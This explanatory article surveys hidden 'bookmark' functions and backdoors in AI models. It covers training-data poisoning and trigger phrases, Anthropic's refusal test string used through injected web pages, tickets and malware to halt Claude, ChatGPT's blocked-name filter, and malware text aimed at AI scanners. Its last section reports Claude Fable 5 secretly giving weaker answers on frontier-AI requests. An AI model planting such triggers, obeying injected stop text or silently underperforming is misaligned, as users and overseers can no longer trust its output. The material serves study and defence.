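# Undocumented "bookmark" queries: hidden functions that developers leave in AI models

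## What a "bookmark" in a model is and where it can sit

A "bookmark" in an AI model is an undocumented function that a developer adds on purpose and that runs only on a certain input or under a certain condition. The model answers normally unless a user types a particular phrase, or asks on a particular date or about a particular subject, in which case it gives a different result, such as a refusal, a hidden message, a deliberately worse answer or confidential text. A "bookmark query" is the input that triggers the function.

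Developers often build such functions for mundane reasons. Programmers want to trigger a rare response on demand, support staff want a way into a customer's system when the customer has lost the password, and a company may want proof that a rival's model is a copy of its own. An attacker, who may be an employee or an outsider, can use the same techniques to extract data or to stop a model at a chosen moment. The mechanism hardly changes with the purpose, so a customer who finds a hidden function learns little about why it is there.

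### The word and its definitions

"Bookmark" translates the Russian *zakladka*. In everyday use, a zakladka is a marker in a document. Collabora's *Вставка закладки*, a help page for an office program, explains how to insert one. In computer security, a zakladka is something that someone has put inside a product for later use.

The security sense of "bookmark" has an official definition in *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации* (1999), a guiding document of Гостехкомиссия, the State Technical Commission under the Russian president. The document first defines an undeclared capability as any capability of a program that the documentation omits or describes incorrectly, and whose use could breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information the program handles. It gives the planted function, or software zakladka, as an example of how such a capability arises.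 A zakladka is deliberately put into the software and, under certain conditions (explained as "input data"), starts functions that the documentation does not describe and that lead to such a breach.

The definition does not depend on motive. If a well-meaning programmer leaves in a test routine that lets anyone who knows of it halt the program, the routine meets the definition, since a halt is a loss of availability. A secret marker that only proves ownership and harms nobody would not meet it, although it is a bookmark in the broader sense of a deliberate, conditional and undocumented function. The commission wrote for laboratories that inspect security software at four levels of thoroughness, so it defined a planted function as made of procedures, branches or operators, which an inspector can point to in a program's source text. This part of the definition is hard to apply to AI models.

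These terms are still in use. *Криптография и клептография*, an itsec.ru article by cryptography specialists Alexey Zhukov and Alexandra Markelova, quotes a 2006 Russian national standard with nearly the same definition and treats *zakladka*, "loophole" and "backdoor" as synonyms. In June 2026 Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which took over the commission's work, approved a new method for finding undeclared capabilities in software, according to delret.ru's monthly news digest, *Ежемесячная подборка новостей* (2026).

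The central bank has since applied the word to AI. Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026), a notice dated June 16, announced recommendations that the bank called its first document to systematize the risks of adopting AI. Under the recommendations, Банк России's *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности*, financial firms should draw up a threat model that covers, among other attacks, the insertion of a "backdoor (zakladka)" into an AI model. Such a model behaves as expected under standard conditions but produces the result the intruder wants when someone uses the zakladka.

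In its 1999 text, the commission compared a program with its documentation. The bank's 2026 text compares a model's behavior with what its user expects, and it assumes an intruder from inside or outside the organization. The difference matters for vendors because an undocumented test function that their engineers left in a model easily fits the 1999 text, but fits the 2026 text only if those engineers count as intruders. The bank does separately name deliberate or careless acts by a supplier's staff as a source of risk.

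In English, "backdoor" mainly refers to access. The glossary of NIST, the US standards body, gives its main meaning as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, defines *back door* as a security hole that designers or maintainers leave in place on purpose, for motives that are "not always sinister". AI researchers use "backdoor" more loosely, for a hidden trigger and effect that give someone a result the user has not agreed to. An outsider can plant one by tampering with training data without the builders' knowledge, so a backdoor is not always the builders' bookmark.

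### Four parts and three views of one system

In *Backdoors*, the security researchers Thomas and Francillon try to replace this loose usage with a definition an analyst could test. They divide a backdoor into four components and argue that it cannot work without all four.

One of their examples is a mobile-network router made by Quanta. The input source is the channel the signal comes through, not the value sent through it. Here it is a network connection. The trigger is a test of whether the message begins with the text "HELODBG". If it does, the device runs the payload, which starts a remote-login service with full administrator rights and no password. The privileged state is the resulting condition of the device, with a command line open to a stranger. An input source need not involve a person. It can be a system clock, in which case the trigger is a date.

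To say what makes such a construct a backdoor, Thomas and Francillon describe a system as a finite state machine, a standard way of modeling a program as a set of states with rules for moving between them. In their notation a machine is

θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ),

where S is the set of states, i the starting state, F the final states, Σ the conditions that cause a move, and δ the rule that gives the next state for each state and condition. They then compare several such machines for the same product. One contains what the developer knows and intends, one what the system actually does, and one what the user expects. (An analyst who takes the product apart builds a further machine, and has detected the backdoor once that machine contains the trigger, the payload and the path from one to the other.) A backdoor is present, wholly or partly, in the developer's machine and the actual one, and absent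 from the user's.

An accidental bug is in the actual system, but neither the developer nor the user knows about it. An open feature for privileged access, such as a documented administrator login, is in the system and known to both. An intentional backdoor is in the system and known to the developer but not the user, and someone wrote an explicit instruction that performs the step from trigger to payload. In a deniable backdoor, that step looks like a programming error. The user does not expect it, and nobody can establish whether the developer did. Thomas and Francillon discuss a version of the web server Nginx in which other researchers had planted a flaw of this kind, built on variables that the program uses before giving them a value. They concede that a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability cannot be distinguished on technical evidence alone.

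Manufacturers often blame leftover debug code when someone finds a backdoor in their product. In Thomas and Francillon's scheme, however, such code has the same pattern as an intentional backdoor: a programmer wrote it, the device contains it, and the user does not expect it. Thomas and Francillon, who also note how often manufacturers give this explanation, examined eleven real backdoors, found an explicit step from trigger to payload in every one, and concluded that the implementers should be held accountable. This seems right, but the explicit step shows only that someone wrote the function deliberately, and they may not have meant it to ship. The scheme also assumes "the developer" has a single view of the system, whereas a company has many employees, and the one who knew about the test command may have left years ago.

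### Why developers leave test functions in

Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the code-scanning company Veracode, reflected the ambiguity in the title of a talk, *Backdoors and other Developer Introduced 'Features'*. Wysopal (2007) sorted the backdoors that analysts had found in ordinary applications into special credentials, hidden functionality, unintended network activity and manipulation of security-critical parameters. A month earlier, Veracode (2007) had advertised the same research as a study of vulnerabilities that developers embed in application code to get past authentication or other controls.

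The examples come from a presentation earlier that year, *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (Wysopal and Eng, 2007). Borland's Interbase database accepted the username "politically" with the password "correct" for over seven years, until the company opened the source code and outsiders read it. The shopping-cart program Cart32 had a web address that let anyone change the administrator's password without knowing the old one, and the presenters commented only, "Backdoor or lazy developer?" Their category of hidden functionality includes undocumented commands and leftover debug code. The time-dependent variants include "time bombs", which act on a set date.

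The evidence about why developers leave backdoors comes mostly from practitioners' accounts. According to Wysopal and Eng's white paper, *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, manufacturers of network appliances frequently build in backdoors for customer support, and some programmers add one just because they can, with no plan to use it. A contributor to the Secure Coding mailing list recalled in 2010 that the usual purpose was to observe running code or give the developer an interface for testing, and that malicious cases had turned up only a couple of times. This is one person's recollection, and it may undercount malicious backdoors, which are presumably better hidden.

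The best-documented precedent is a debugging option in the mail program sendmail. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that began to spread to thousands of Unix machines on the early internet on November 2, 1988, used this option as one of its ways in, as Spafford (1989) explained in *The Internet Worm*. The worm connected to sendmail as if to deliver a message, issued the command DEBUG, and then gave a series of commands in place of the recipient's address, which sendmail ran. In the terms of Thomas and Francillon, the input source was the mail connection, the trigger was the word DEBUG, the payload passed the message to a command interpreter, and the privileged state was a stranger's ability to run commands on the machine.

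The option existed so that testers could check that mail was reaching a site without running the routines that look up addresses, and could display the state of the mail system without sending anything. Sendmail was hard to configure, so administrators used the option often, and Spafford noted that many of them, and many vendors, left it on. *Sendmail Debug Mode*, an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a rumor that the program's author instead wanted a way around the security of a machine he was using for tests. It also says that several people had told Berkeley, where this version of Unix originated, that the option was on by default. Berkeley's next release and Sun's releases still shipped with it on. Some sites switched it off themselves, though this was harder for those that had only the compiled program.

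Programmers were arguing about the lesson within weeks. In the Usenet discussion *Putting trouble-shooting into binaries*, one participant said that the fault was letting the debug mode run shell commands, and that administrators could turn debugging back on once they had patched this. Another objected only that the feature was undocumented and on by default, and said he would accept even a "suicidal test feature" if someone had to switch it on first. A third warned against concluding that debugging code has no place in released software, because anyone who has done technical support knows how useful it is. Each of them had a point, but the second objection is the one that applies to AI products, because it would let developers keep their tools as long as customers know about them and they are off by default.

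How long such functions survive depends heavily on whether outsiders can read the code. Wysopal and Eng observed that people tend to find backdoors in open source code quickly, while those in compiled programs can last for years. Hidden functions are harder to find in AI models than in either kind of software.

### How training puts a condition into weights

A neural network, the kind of system behind current AI models, is a long calculation. A language model turns the words of a query into numbers, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. The Russian security company Kaspersky notes in its guide *Models* that large models sometimes contain trillions of weights and, unlike conventional software, have no code with clear variables and instructions for a reader to follow.

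Developers set a model's weights by training rather than by hand. Training starts from more or less random values, feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a very large number of these steps, the weights encode the patterns in the data. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller scale. A company continues training an existing model on a limited set of examples, for instance to give it a certain tone or make it better at legal questions.

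To plant a condition, a developer needs only to choose the examples. Suppose the developer wants the model to give a fixed reply whenever a query contains a secret phrase t. The training set then holds ordinary queries x with ordinary answers y, and some queries with the phrase added, paired with the fixed reply y*. Training looks for weights w that make the total error small:

L(w) = Σ error(f_w(x), y) + Σ error(f_w(x + t), y*),

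where f_w(x) is the model's output for the query x. The first sum rewards the model for behaving normally when the phrase is absent, the second for giving the fixed reply when it is present. Only weights that make the output depend on the phrase can keep both sums low, so the adjustment process arrives at such weights. The ordinary examples matter as much as the secret ones, because without them the model would drift toward giving the fixed reply everywhere, and users would notice.

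Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a poisoned model as one that has learned a conditional instruction, of the form "if this phrase appears, do that", and behaves normally under almost all other conditions. The model contains no hidden program. Kaspersky distinguishes two ways to poison a model: mixing planted examples into the training data and retraining on everything, or fine-tuning on the planted examples alone. Neither requires the resources of a large company once a trained model is available. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes "BadSeek", an open model that an engineer made over a weekend and that slips backdoors into some of the code it writes. In *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages* (2024), Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues used simple fine-tuning to embed a text that the model reveals only in reply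 to one specific query. They say this could be used to carry secret messages or to give the model a fingerprint, a hidden identifier that lets the owner check whether others are respecting the license.

The older definitions start to fail here. The 1999 guiding document directs inspectors to procedures and branches, and a condition in the weights is neither. Thomas and Francillon test for intent by looking for an explicit step from trigger to payload, but in the weights an analyst finds only numbers, with the planted condition spread among everything else the model does. Ordinary training can also leave a model with odd reactions to particular phrases that nobody planned, so on technical evidence alone a developer can always deny having planted one. Proof of intent has to come from outside the model, from the training examples and the records of who added them, much as version histories can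 show who inserted a suspicious line of code.

Finding a bookmark also depends on the investigator's access. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the answers, like anyone using a chatbot over the internet. With white-box access, they also have the model's weights and structure. For a conventional program, the difference is nearly decisive, because anyone with the source code can read the condition in it. The difference is smaller for a model, but white-box access still allows measurements of the internal calculation that querying cannot replace.

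### Where a hidden condition can sit

The weights are only one part of what people call "the model". A commercial chatbot is a chain of parts, and someone can attach a condition to any of them.

When the condition is stored in the weights, anyone who copies or downloads the model also gets the hidden behavior, and there is no separate piece to delete.

The architecture is the plan of the calculation: which layers exist and in what order the numbers pass through them. Someone can change this plan after training has finished. Kaspersky describes adding a small extra network that watches the input for the trigger, along with a block that decides the output when the trigger appears. This is cheaper than poisoning the training data and leaves performance on ordinary inputs untouched. Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models* gives an example in which researchers altered YOLO, a widely used program for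 detecting objects in video, so that it ignored people whenever a cup was also in the picture. A branch of this sort can survive further training, so a customer who fine-tunes a purchased model does not necessarily get rid of it. (Certain file formats for models can also contain ordinary program code, which runs when somebody loads the file. That is a software bookmark of the traditional type, with a model as its packaging.)

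A bookmark can also sit in the text that surrounds a query. A language model receives a single run of text, which a prompt template assembles from the user's message and the earlier conversation. The template is a short script that developers usually distribute with the weights, so it can contain an "if" statement. A chatbot's operator can also place instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and users normally do not see them. A hidden condition there is a sentence in plain language, such as an instruction to answer briefly if the user mentions a certain company. Adding it takes no training or special skill, and the operator can remove it an hour later without leaving a trace in the model.

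A filter is separate from the model. It may be a list of forbidden words or a second, smaller model that classifies texts, and it checks the user's query or the model's answer. If it finds a match, it blocks the exchange or cuts it off, so a user can get no answer even when the model's weights contain no hidden functions.

The operator can also change how the service answers while it is running, by sending some queries to a cheaper model, limiting how much computation an answer may use, or altering the model's internal numbers as it calculates. These changes may depend on the user's account, their country or the time of day, rather than on the wording of the query. The Bank of Russia's list of threats includes an intruder with direct access who replaces the model to control its behavior, and an operator already has that access.

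The places a customer should worry about depend on how they obtained the model. If they downloaded it and run it on their own machines, they have the weights, the architecture and the template, and no outside operator handles their queries or the answers. If they use it over the internet, a condition may be in any of these places, and they all look the same from outside. For example, a word list and the weights can produce identically worded refusals.

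A documented component can also hide a loophole. Zhukov and Markelova note that some encryption algorithms with built-in loopholes were part of international standards, so the algorithms were public and legal to use, but their weaknesses were not disclosed. They also distinguish knowing about a loophole from being able to use it. A user who takes the product apart may find the loophole but still lack the secret key, which only the developer holds. The same is true of a model whose trigger is a long secret phrase. The table below sorts functions by these differences, and "documented" there means that the vendor has told users about both the effect and the component that produces it.

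| Function | Who knows of it | Documented? | Can the user see it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaw | Nobody, until someone stumbles on it | No | Often, as an odd answer with no visible cause |
| Leftover debug or test code | The programmers who wrote it, some of whom may have left | Rarely | Yes, if they happen on the command |
| Test string (a fixed text with which customers can provoke a rare response) | The vendor and any customer who reads the manual | Yes | Yes |
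| Fingerprint | The model's owner | Usually not, since the query must stay secret | Only by entering the secret query |
| Backdoor, deniable or not | Whoever planted it | No | Seldom, and it may pass for an ordinary error |
| Filter around a hosted model | The operator | Sometimes, in general terms | They see the refusal, seldom the rule |
| Change the operator makes at run time | The operator | Varies | Seldom |
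| Open privileged feature, e.g., an administrator login | Everyone | Yes | Yes |

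## Test strings and name filters that stopped commercial chatbots

In early 2026, people found that a test string Anthropic had published for software testers could stop its chatbot Claude from responding, even from inside a web page or file. In late 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT cut off its replies whenever one of six names came up. Neither the string nor the filter was a malicious bookmark, since Anthropic had documented its string and OpenAI apparently meant its filter as a safeguard. But both let anyone who knew the words stop the chatbot, and many people tried it and recorded the results.

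### Why Anthropic published the string

Businesses build Claude into their products through an API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive its answer. The answer often streams, arriving in pieces while the model is still producing it. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has run classifiers, which sort text into permitted and forbidden, on these streams. When a classifier detects a breach of Anthropic's policies, the answer stops, possibly mid-sentence. The customer's program receives the unfinished answer and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, but no message to show the user.

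Developers have to write and test code that handles refusals, which is awkward if the only way to provoke one is to write something forbidden. Anthropic's documentation of September 2025 therefore gave them a test string to use as their prompt. It consisted of a label in capitals describing its purpose, followed by 64 hexadecimal digits. There are 16^64 (about 10^77) possible endings, so nobody would type the right one by accident or find it by guessing. The security writer Nick Frichette explains that the string produced a refusal every time (Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*), so developers could test details such as what to do with the half-finished answer. Anthropic documented a second string for another rare response, but it did not work reliably in Frichette's limited tests.

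Similarly, antivirus scanners deliberately flag a harmless file called EICAR so that customers can check that a scanner works without handling a real virus. Customers run the EICAR test on their own machines, but outsiders could put Anthropic's string in text that someone else's Claude was going to read.

### How one occurrence blocked a whole conversation

Suppose a company uses Claude to summarize support tickets, and a customer pastes the string into a ticket. When an employee asks for a summary, the company's program fetches the ticket and adds its text to the conversation. The check responds to the string as it would if a tester had typed it. The answer ends in a refusal, but so far the company has lost only this one summary.

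The employee then asks about a different ticket and gets another refusal. The model does not remember earlier exchanges by itself, so the program sends the whole conversation again with each question. If H_k is the text that it sends at turn k, a_k the answer and m_{k+1} the next message, then

H_{k+1} = H_k + a_k + m_{k+1}.

Everything in H_k is also in H_{k+1} and every later version, so once the history contains the string, refusals continue until someone removes it, however innocent the new questions are. Frichette calls such an injection "sticky". Anthropic told developers to remove or update the refused turn before continuing, and warned that refusals would otherwise persist. A program that only retries will keep getting refusals, while one that clears the whole history recovers but loses the earlier conversation.

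Someone has to notice a refusal before they can clear the history. According to the current version of Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. In a batch of requests, a refused one is also marked "succeeded".

Test strings matter most when the model's job is to check something. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, the privacy and security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes an automated assessment that takes in a design document or source code and asks the model which checks to run on it. If the document contains the string in a comment or footer, the run ends before the first check, and the record can look like a normal completion, so the submitter escapes the audit. He recommends recording such a run as "assessment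 incomplete" and repeating it by another route. Frichette adds that a customer on a shared service could use the string in their own sessions to block automated compliance checks on them.

In March 2026, someone put the string on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent built on Claude, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch". The agent ran on a schedule and fetched that page. According to the agent's own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), each session stopped without an error message. The logs showed usage policy violations, so the people and software involved suspected the agent's Wikipedia task and removed it. The runs kept failing, and finding the cause took another twelve hours.

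To fix the problem, the agent's maintainer added code that replaces the string before it reaches the model, and cleared the saved context, which still contained the string from earlier runs. Both steps were needed, because filtering new pages leaves the old copy in place, and clearing the context works only until the agent next opens the page. The agent's own account of its failure is not ideal evidence, but it fits the rule that Anthropic documented. Other developers reacted in the same way. According to a description on Traces, the agent program Clawdbot removes the string so that it cannot poison session transcripts.

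### Pranks, site owners and malware

The string had been in the documentation for months before it became widely known. In January 2026 Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that giving Claude a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asking "what is this?" was apparently enough to stop it, because the page contained the string. Moratti predicted that people would put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or use it to break programs that scrape text from websites.

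Site owners took up the second idea. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam from language models, put the string on every page of his site, after which Claude answered a question about one page with a notice that its safety filters had paused the chat. In Aphyr's tests the string worked only where the page marked it as code, not in ordinary paragraphs or headers. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page, so a newly added string might take days to work. A reader wrote that he had tried the same thing earlier without success, but had not thought of marking the string as code. By February 13, when cerement (2026), in *of agents and refusals*, put the string on another personal page, the trick had been "making the rounds" for a couple of days. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which tested a trained-in trigger that disabled models, had already suggested that publishers could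 guard their pages this way.

Frichette notes that malware containing the string has been found in the wild. The security company Dataminr reported that a group called TeamPCP used Anthropic's refusal strings to block AI-based code analysis. Its report covers the group's activity around May 2026, when the alleged source code of Shai-Hulud 3.0, a self-copying program, appeared online. The report is good evidence of the group's intent, but it does not establish how many analysis tools stopped.

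By then the string was losing its effect. In a late April Hacker News discussion, one commenter said they had tried it on Claude Opus 4.7, which kept responding and could repeat the string back. Frichette writes that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had patched the behavior, and the current documentation no longer includes a test string.

The patch removed one reliable trigger, but refusals and the rule about clearing the history remained. Malware authors could still try to provoke a refusal with text on a subject the filters forbid. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (June 2026) drew attention to spyware that did this. The trick can disrupt tools that pass the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, but conventional scanning still works. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that if the safety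 filter is triggered first, the analyst gets no verdict, even when the underlying model could have identified the malware.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Over the last weekend of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT, in a version OpenAI has since replaced, could not write "David Mayer". It replied that it was unable to produce a response, and the chat ended. The AI Incident Database's *David Mayer* entry lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Tests by 404 Media found that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, triggered the same failure.

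Willison pointed out in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that OpenAI's API still produced the names and only the consumer apps failed. The block was therefore in a filter that OpenAI had put around the model in its apps, not in the model's weights. Anthropic's test string, by contrast, worked on customers' API requests as well as in Claude's chat window.

OpenAI explained only the block on "David Mayer". Its spokesperson said that a tool had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to ZME Science, and Mind Matters quotes a report that this was one of the company's internal privacy tools. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that "David Mayer" worked again by that Tuesday, but that the other five names were still blocked and OpenAI had not answered the newspaper's questions about them. The Independent also asked ChatGPT, which suggested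 privacy concerns, biased data and incomplete datasets as reasons. Its answer is weak evidence, since a chatbot has no special access to the filters around it.

The reasons for blocking the other names are guesses, some better supported than others. Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained in 2023 that ChatGPT made up damaging claims about him. Benj Edwards, who covered the affair for Ars Technica, wrote in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that the filter was hard-coded and dated from April 2023, after that dispute. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had publicly explained how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data, and Techdirt concluded that the company had apparently met his request by blocking his name. Nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list. Users of OpenAI's forum recalled in *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* that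 somebody had reported his name about four months earlier, so at least one block was in place months before the press covered the story.

Edwards's article, which survives as a repost in Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, warned that a website could keep ChatGPT from processing its text by including a forbidden name. It also described a harm to people who share a filtered name, which a random string cannot cause. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with one of them in class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list.

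### Whether the fault lay in the integration

Frichette argues that the test string was "not a vulnerability in Claude itself" but a risk that arises when developers feed untrusted text into a prompt without safeguards. This is largely right. Anthropic had documented the string, the field that signals a refusal, and the need to reset the conversation, and a developer who followed this guidance would have lost one answer rather than a whole session. Any application that reads strangers' text needs the same precautions, as the later spyware showed. When a reader complained that Aphyr had given the trick away, another replied that it was "plain as day" in Anthropic's documentation.

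But some of the products that stopped were Anthropic's own, so bad integration by outside developers can't explain those cases. The paused chat on Aphyr's screen was in Claude's chat application, and Frichette lists Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, among the systems the string affected. Anthropic's documentation told customers to use the string as their prompt but did not warn that it would work equally well in a web page or a file that Claude opened on its own. By the standard of the 1999 Russian guiding document, one could argue that Anthropic had declared the string but not all the places it would work.

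The string's design made this worse because it worked in live products whether or not the customer was testing anything. Anthropic had documented it, but had not met the other condition from the 1988 Usenet discussion, that it be off by default. A commenter on Aphyr's blog proposed accepting the trigger in the technical part of a request, where only the developer can write, and ignoring it in the text. Sendmail's DEBUG command had a similar flaw, since testers and strangers reached it through the same mail connection. Developers can share the blame for handling refusals poorly, but only Anthropic could change where the trigger worked, and its patch protected every customer at once.

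### When nobody has published the string

Documenting the string helped defenders as much as attackers. Developers could filter it because they knew what it looked like. The maintainers of the Wikipedia agent still needed twelve hours, even though the string was public and the vandal's comment mentioned a kill switch. If the string were undocumented, customers would see the same silent stops and have nothing to search for. They could still clear the history, watch for a rise in refusals and pass the work to a person or another system, as Frichette recommends, but they could not filter the trigger and would depend on the vendor to admit that it exists.

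An outsider would also have trouble finding a trigger as long and random as Anthropic's. The danger would then come from a leak or from people who already knew the string, such as current or former employees. A trigger made of ordinary words offers much less protection because users will stumble on it, as they did with the names in ChatGPT. When morattisec questioned Claude about further strings, Claude suspected manipulation and restricted its own browsing. The post describes this as a probable defense against people searching for undocumented strings, but general caution about manipulation would explain it equally well.

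The Hacker News discussion concerned what looked like an undocumented trigger of the ordinary-word type. A user created an empty project whose change history contained a short piece of data mentioning OpenClaw, an independent agent program, and then typed "hi" to Claude Code. The session disconnected at once, and the account showed its usage allowance as used up. A second user got a message saying that extra usage required payment, and a third was charged $0.20 for the one prompt. Others could not reproduce any of this, and one had managed an OpenClaw installation through Claude Code for weeks without trouble. Commenters guessed that the cause was a crude check to stop subscribers from running outside agents at a flat price, a bug, or a trial limited to some accounts. They could not confirm the cause from outside, since the suspected trigger, unlike the test string, was not documented.

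### How often it happens

A fixed text can halt a commercial chatbot. Several people have reproduced the effect, and Anthropic has documented how it works. These reports are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people rarely write about the pages that failed to stop Claude. One Hacker News commenter said that puzzle-makers in hacking competitions often add refusal strings and that models ignore them. The reports are just as likely to understate the frequency, since a stop that looks like a normal completion may go unnoticed. Only the vendors, whose servers return the refusals, could count them.

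The closest thing to a measurement comes from malware. Ryan Fetterman of Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI analysis tools (Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*). The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of test runs. Such text has to be in plain language to work, so a scanner can always find it. One early comment, which falsely described a malicious script as harmless, reappeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four sources. The samples cover several kinds of trick, and because Fetterman found them by searching for such text, they don't show what share of all malware contains it.

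## Deployed models that answered worse under conditions users could not see

A deliberately weaker answer in a chatbot's usual confident tone gives users no warning that something has gone wrong, unlike a reply that stops in the middle. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave weaker answers when someone seemed to be using it to develop frontier AI, and did not tell them. Anthropic had described the practice in the model's documentation, and it backed down within about two days.

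The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether anyone intended this.

### A paragraph on page 13

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For the public version, the company added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

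Anthropic treated "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, differently. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with each major model. Its examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing machine-learning chips. Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Fable 5 would still answer under its own name, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

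This passage was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The outcry started with people who had read the passage. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune report *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, dates the outcry to within hours of the release, which was hardly long enough for anyone to notice a pattern of bad answers.

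### How an operator can weaken a model while it runs

Prompt modification is the simplest of the methods Anthropic named. The operator's software changes the text before the model reads it, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.

Steering acts on the calculation itself. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can record these lists for two contrasting sets of texts, such as expert and superficial answers, and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction from one kind of answer toward the other. While the model works on a request, the operator's software adds a multiple of it:

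h′ = h + αv,

where α sets how strong the push is. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the weights, though only by means of a small add-on. In its most common form, the developer keeps each large table of weights W as it is and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product serves as a correction:

W′ = W + BA.

The operator can load the correction for one request and leave it out for the next.

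The model gave worse answers when a classifier labeled a request as related to frontier development, so there was no fixed trigger phrase for users to discover by accident. Rewording a question might have changed the label, but the user would not have known.

Anthropic gave the methods only as examples and did not specify which ones it used. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised after the reversal, confirms that the first version modified Claude's capabilities at run time. Early prototypes made running copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning, which the company tracked as a possible sign of distress in the model. Weakening a model evidently can disturb it in ways an observer might notice, but Anthropic tuned the launched version until it caused no increase in apparent distress.

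### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up AI development as a whole. In particular, it feared that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but such a ban is least effective against the people most willing to break it, and Anthropic wanted a safeguard that would work on them.

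Anthropic gave a separate, practical reason for keeping the limits secret. In its explanation from the day of the reversal, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The argument for hiding the reaction is sound, though limited. A classifier scores each request and reacts when the score passes a threshold. A rival who sees every reaction can reword a request until it gets through. To catch the reworded versions, the developer has to lower the threshold, which also triggers reactions to harmless requests. If the rival never learns which attempts the classifier caught, the developer can keep the threshold high and avoid affecting most users.

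But an innocent user whose request the classifier had misjudged would not have known either, so Anthropic would not have received the complaints that normally expose such errors. Outsiders could not check the claim of "very few false positives". The safeguard was also weaker against serious rivals than the argument implies, because Anthropic had announced it. A well-funded laboratory could have given the same task to other models and compared the results.

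### What the critics objected to

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* attributes the outrage to Anthropic withholding its best capabilities from AI research in particular, and doing so silently. The essay says either would probably have caused an uproar by itself, but acknowledges that the target was narrower than AI research as a whole.

Much of the criticism was about Anthropic withholding help. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that medical researchers would also lose help with the AI part of their work. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov pointed out that Anthropic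 had trained its models on the open internet and then objected to others learning from Claude. These objections apply equally to an open refusal, and not everyone shared them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from developing frontier models with Claude, even if some were commercial.

Few people defended the secrecy. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". According to Understanding AI, he also wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Others feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model, because a low score might reflect the safeguard rather than the model's ability.

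How much trust users actually lost depends on who they were. Suppose that one ordinary answer in ten is bad and that every weakened answer is bad. If Anthropic weakens a share s of someone's answers, the probability that a given bad answer came from the safeguard is

s / (s + 0.1(1 − s)).

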